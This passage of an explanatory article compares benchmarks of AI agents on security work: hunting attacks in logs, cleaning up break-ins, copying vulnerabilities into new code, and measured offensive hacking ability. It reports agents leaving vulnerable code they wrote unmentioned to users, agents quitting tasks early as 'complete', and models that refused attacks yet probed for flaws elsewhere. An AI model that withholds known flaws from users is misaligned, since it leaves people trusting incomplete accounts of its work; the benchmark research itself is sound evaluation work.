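Spending more helped only a little. Opus 4.6 found twice as many events as GPT-5 but cost $17.98 per run, compared with $1.07. Each agent could make 50 database queries, but Black Hat MEA notes that some models stopped early because they treated the task as complete. A better harness could make them continue.

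That is also Simbian's sales pitch. The company ran the models in a simple loop and concluded that they need a "sophisticated harness", which it sells. Kumar says Simbian has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems with some of these techniques, but that figure is based on a different measure and different data. Results from Simbian's own product on the benchmark would be better evidence. The tested models are also old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do in December.

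GreyNoise's AI Cyber Index, published on 12 November, covers related work with newer results. In each of its 145 problems, a model either writes a rule for detecting an attack or lists the evidence of one. For the invoice theft, a rule might flag any account that opens more than 100 invoices in a minute. GreyNoise runs each rule on recorded data and compares the result with its own labels, so the score doesn't depend on how convincing the rule looks. It also reports refusals, time and cost. The data comes from GreyNoise's business of monitoring attacks on internet-facing systems, so the results may not carry over to an attack by an employee inside a company's network.

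### Cleaning up after a break-in

Once the owner of the invoicing program knows about the theft, she has to work out how the thief got in and what he changed. He may have added a scheduled job that reinstalls his malware whenever someone deletes it. Security specialists call this persistence, and patching the original flaw would not remove the job.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this work on ten cloud servers that the researchers had hacked, using attacks chosen to resemble those on 372 real compromised servers. Each agent received a frozen copy of a server's disk and a security product's alerts and scan results. It then wrote reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the damage. Three AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

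None of the 23 models found every problem on even one server and planned a remedy for each. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. The agents handled problems mentioned in the alerts fairly well but were worse at searching the disk for problems that had triggered no alert. On average, they detected 75.4% of what the researchers call intrusion entities, but only 58.8% of the persistence mechanisms.

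Every model was better at detecting problems than at planning how to deal with them, by 34.7 percentage points in GPT-5.5's case. Wang and colleagues say agents tended to propose the obvious first fix but seldom completed the rest. This resembles the partial repairs in Collinear's token-revocation task.

The agents in *SecRespond* never carried out their plans, so the scores don't show whether a plan would have worked or taken down a server that customers were using. A company would need to test plans on a copy of its systems before letting an agent act on the real ones.

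### Writing new code

Two of the Cyber Index's tests require an agent to write code, but only to repair a flaw. Developers use agents far more often to add features. For example, if an app's invoice page doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the user, an agent asked to add a similar page for credit notes may copy the flaw.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. In the first experiment, agents wrote small web applications in a project that already contained up to five others, which they didn't need for the task. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, then attacked the new one to see whether it was safe.

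Three agents attempted 96 tasks, made up of 24 applications in each of four programming frameworks. Compared with an otherwise empty project, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4 points.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, where an agent has to read the surrounding code to do the job. The researchers removed a section of code that had once contained a memory error and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description. The two versions of each task differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check.

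Across 20 such pairs, the share of secure results was 35.4 points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. All five agents did worse, by 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, writing secure code in 91 of 100 runs when the nearby example was secure and in 42 of 100 when it was insecure. The same model came first in Vercel's July results for finding vulnerabilities, so being good at finding flaws evidently doesn't stop a model from copying them.

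Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates with secure and insecure examples from 49 points to 55. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised those rates to 100% and 68%. The reminder takes almost no effort to add, so developers have little reason to leave it out, but neither it nor a warning against copying bugs closed the gap for any agent.

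When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. But agents rarely warned the user about the flaw when they finished the original task. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 never did.

A separate review after each task therefore looks worthwhile. But the researchers requested reviews only of code they knew was vulnerable, so the results don't show how often an agent would raise a false alarm about sound code. AWS's Deception Benchmark suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem, although the models it tested had no tools.

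The 35.4-point gap applies to tasks with closely similar code to copy, which most tasks probably don't have. The team began with 804 flaws that developers had repaired within a single function. An automatic search found similar code elsewhere for 253 of them, and a manual review of about 50 of these produced the final 20. If the rest of the 253 had passed review at the same rate, about one in eight of the original flaws would have qualified. The security test was also narrow, since the code only had to build and handle one input known to trigger the original error.

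Sun and colleagues worry that copied flaws will become examples for later agents, making a codebase steadily less secure. Their experiments cover only one step of that process. But they give another reason to value the repairs the Cyber Index measures, because a repaired function is a better example for the next agent that reads it.

### Attack ability

Artificial Analysis deliberately left exploitation out of the index. Some buyers still need to know how well models can exploit vulnerabilities, either because they hire people to attack their own systems or because they want to know what criminals could do with the same models. Epoch AI judged Anthropic's Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits, and an index that tests models only up to causing a crash would largely miss such an advance.

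Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which measures attack ability directly. Half of the score depends on how far a model gets in breaking into a test network, judged by the network's records, not the model's account. The other half depends on finding flaws in compiled programs without their source code. In the first ranking, 17 of the 18 models got into the network, but only Claude Mythos completed the full test.

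The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a model that had ranked 15th matched Mythos when given a harness designed for attacks. A low rank without a harness is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless.

The ranking soon went out of date. By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had tested 30 models and placed three at what it calls the autonomous frontier. Claude Opus 5 ranked first after gaining full control of the test network in every attempt. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that users can run on their own computers without a provider's filter, ranked seventh. Some models that refused to carry out attacks in one test still looked for vulnerabilities in the other.

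Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it announced the index together with a product for defending against AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter for security teams, is sceptical of the "weapon" label but likes the test's simplicity. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), he points out that real attacks are usually simpler than the puzzles in other benchmarks, because criminals do no more work than they have to.

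A Cyber Index score can't replace a test of this kind, because an agent's repair and attack skills can differ widely, as *BountyBench* showed in 2025. The agents it tested are long out of date, and the gap may be smaller in current ones, but a buyer can't assume it has gone.

Testing a running website from the outside is also different, because the tester can't read the source code. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) covers this with 100 private exercises on web applications and APIs. An agent must complete four steps to solve each one. In the 25 November results, Claude Opus 5 solved the most, with 22, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. On Vercel's test, which provides the source code, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. This reversal only hints that the two skills differ, because the effort settings weren't the same and a gap of ten on 100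 exercises is close to what chance could produce. BB Arena also sells exercises for training AI models, as Collinear does.

### Matching the test to the job

The Cyber Index is most informative for a team that owns its source code and wants to find or repair flaws in it. For other jobs, a buyer can start with a different test:

| Job | Guidance from the Cyber Index | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
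| Repairing a reported flaw in the company's own code | Good, mainly from CWE-Bench-AA | *PatchBench* for difficult repairs in C and C++ |
| Searching source code for unknown flaws | Good, mainly from DeepsecBench-AA | depthfirst's test on whole repositories |
| Testing a running website without its source code | Weak | BB Arena |
| Hunting for attacks in logs | None | Chona and colleagues; GreyNoise |
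| Cleaning up after a break-in | Only for patching the flaw that let the attacker in | Wang and colleagues |
| Writing new features securely | Weak | Sun and colleagues |
| Carrying out authorised attacks | Weak | Booz Allen |

None of these tests covers installing other people's patches, a routine job that may matter more to many companies. Sanabria thinks opportunistic attackers have little need for new flaws because years-old ones still work. A small firm that runs the invoicing program but didn't write it may gain most from an agent that notices a new release, checks that it works with the firm's other software, and installs it the same day. Speed matters because, according to GreyNoise, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers has shrunk from days to minutes.

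A trial is better than any public ranking for jobs that depend on a company's own systems. The owner of the invoicing program could put fake invoices on a test copy, download a few hundred of them from one account, and ask an agent to search that week's logs without telling it what had happened. She should also give it the logs from a week without a staged theft, to see how many false alarms it raises.

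A small trial can rule out a bad model, but it can't show which of two good models is better. If an agent found 16 of 20 staged attacks, its true success rate on such attacks could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The trial should also use the harness the team plans to work with.
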